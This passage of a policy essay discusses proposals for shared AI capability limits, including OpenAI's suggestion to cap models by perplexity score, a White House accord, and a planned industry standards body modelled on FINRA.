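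The other difference is that driving on the left is about as safe as driving on the right, while a lax limit is more dangerous than a strict one. If drivers all agreed to pass schools at 150 kilometres an hour, they would know what to expect from each other, but children would be in great danger. Coordination is a good reason to choose one number from a range of acceptable ones, such as 1% when the gains and losses support anything from 0.1% to 9%. It is not a reason to choose a number outside that range, such as 20%.

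Companies that negotiate a limit among themselves are likely to favour one they can easily meet. Six companies signed the White House Accord on AI in September 2026, agreeing to monitor their models, maintain internal and external checks, and have a board committee oversee the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that all six already did these things, that the accord has no means of enforcement, and that its terms are weaker than what any of them had publicly demanded. The accord sets no risk threshold, and the companies may have accepted what the president was willing to sign. Still, it shows that prominent companies can agree on a standard that requires little of them.

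### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI has since proposed a stronger agreement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT‑3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT‑4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 37%, and 0.8 means about 45%.

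Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* put the proposal in more general terms. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Its main argument for sharing the thresholds is that more cautious companies should not be at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI cites its own pause in September, which it says hurt its competitive position.

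OpenAI's measure may not suit a shared limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI calculated its scores on a private sample of its own code, and that other companies divide text differently and train on different data. Outsiders cannot verify the published scores, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An independent body could partly solve these problems by testing every model on the same secret text and adjusting for how each model divides it.

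Perplexity's omissions would be harder to fix. The score reflects only a model's first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and misses improvements from later stages. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT‑4 and GPT‑5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model is far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as about equally advanced. OpenAI suggests using other evaluations as well, but each one gives companies more to disagree about.

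Nobody has yet linked a perplexity score to a probability of harm either. If developers agreed on 0.7 because it is a round number slightly beyond their current models, they would have a clear threshold, but the danger might begin well before or after it. Pachocki himself says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A condition on monitoring is therefore more useful than the score, since it at least concerns whether people could detect a problem. However, OpenAI has not defined how good the monitoring must be.

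OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Society is the right authority, but the proposal doesn't describe how society would decide. InfoCom notes that the proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that could settle some of these details. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to 李, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for incident reports, accredit auditors, support outside testing before release and define which models count as frontier. The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards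 among themselves before the government became more involved.

The body could make a shared threshold much easier to audit, but it might exclude competitors from the decision. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations but could become subject to the standards later. 李 reports concern that developers of open models would struggle to influence those standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, has said that AI companies' requests for exemptions could look like "moat digging". Companies that want to agree on a limit may therefore need the government's permission even if they write the limit themselves.

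Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that about 400 scientists from 34 countries have signed a letter calling for an oversight body, because they consider the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient. The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and disclose serious incidents. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, did not sign because he thinks the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering mistakes rather than a threat to humanity's existence. But engineering mistakes can still harm outsiders, so his objection is more about how strict the standards should be than about who should set them.

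According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies want to base their organisation on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA operates under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which generally has to approve its rules. The same arrangement could serve as a compromise for AI. The standards body would propose tests and thresholds, and a public regulator would approve them only if it judged the risk they allowed to be acceptable.
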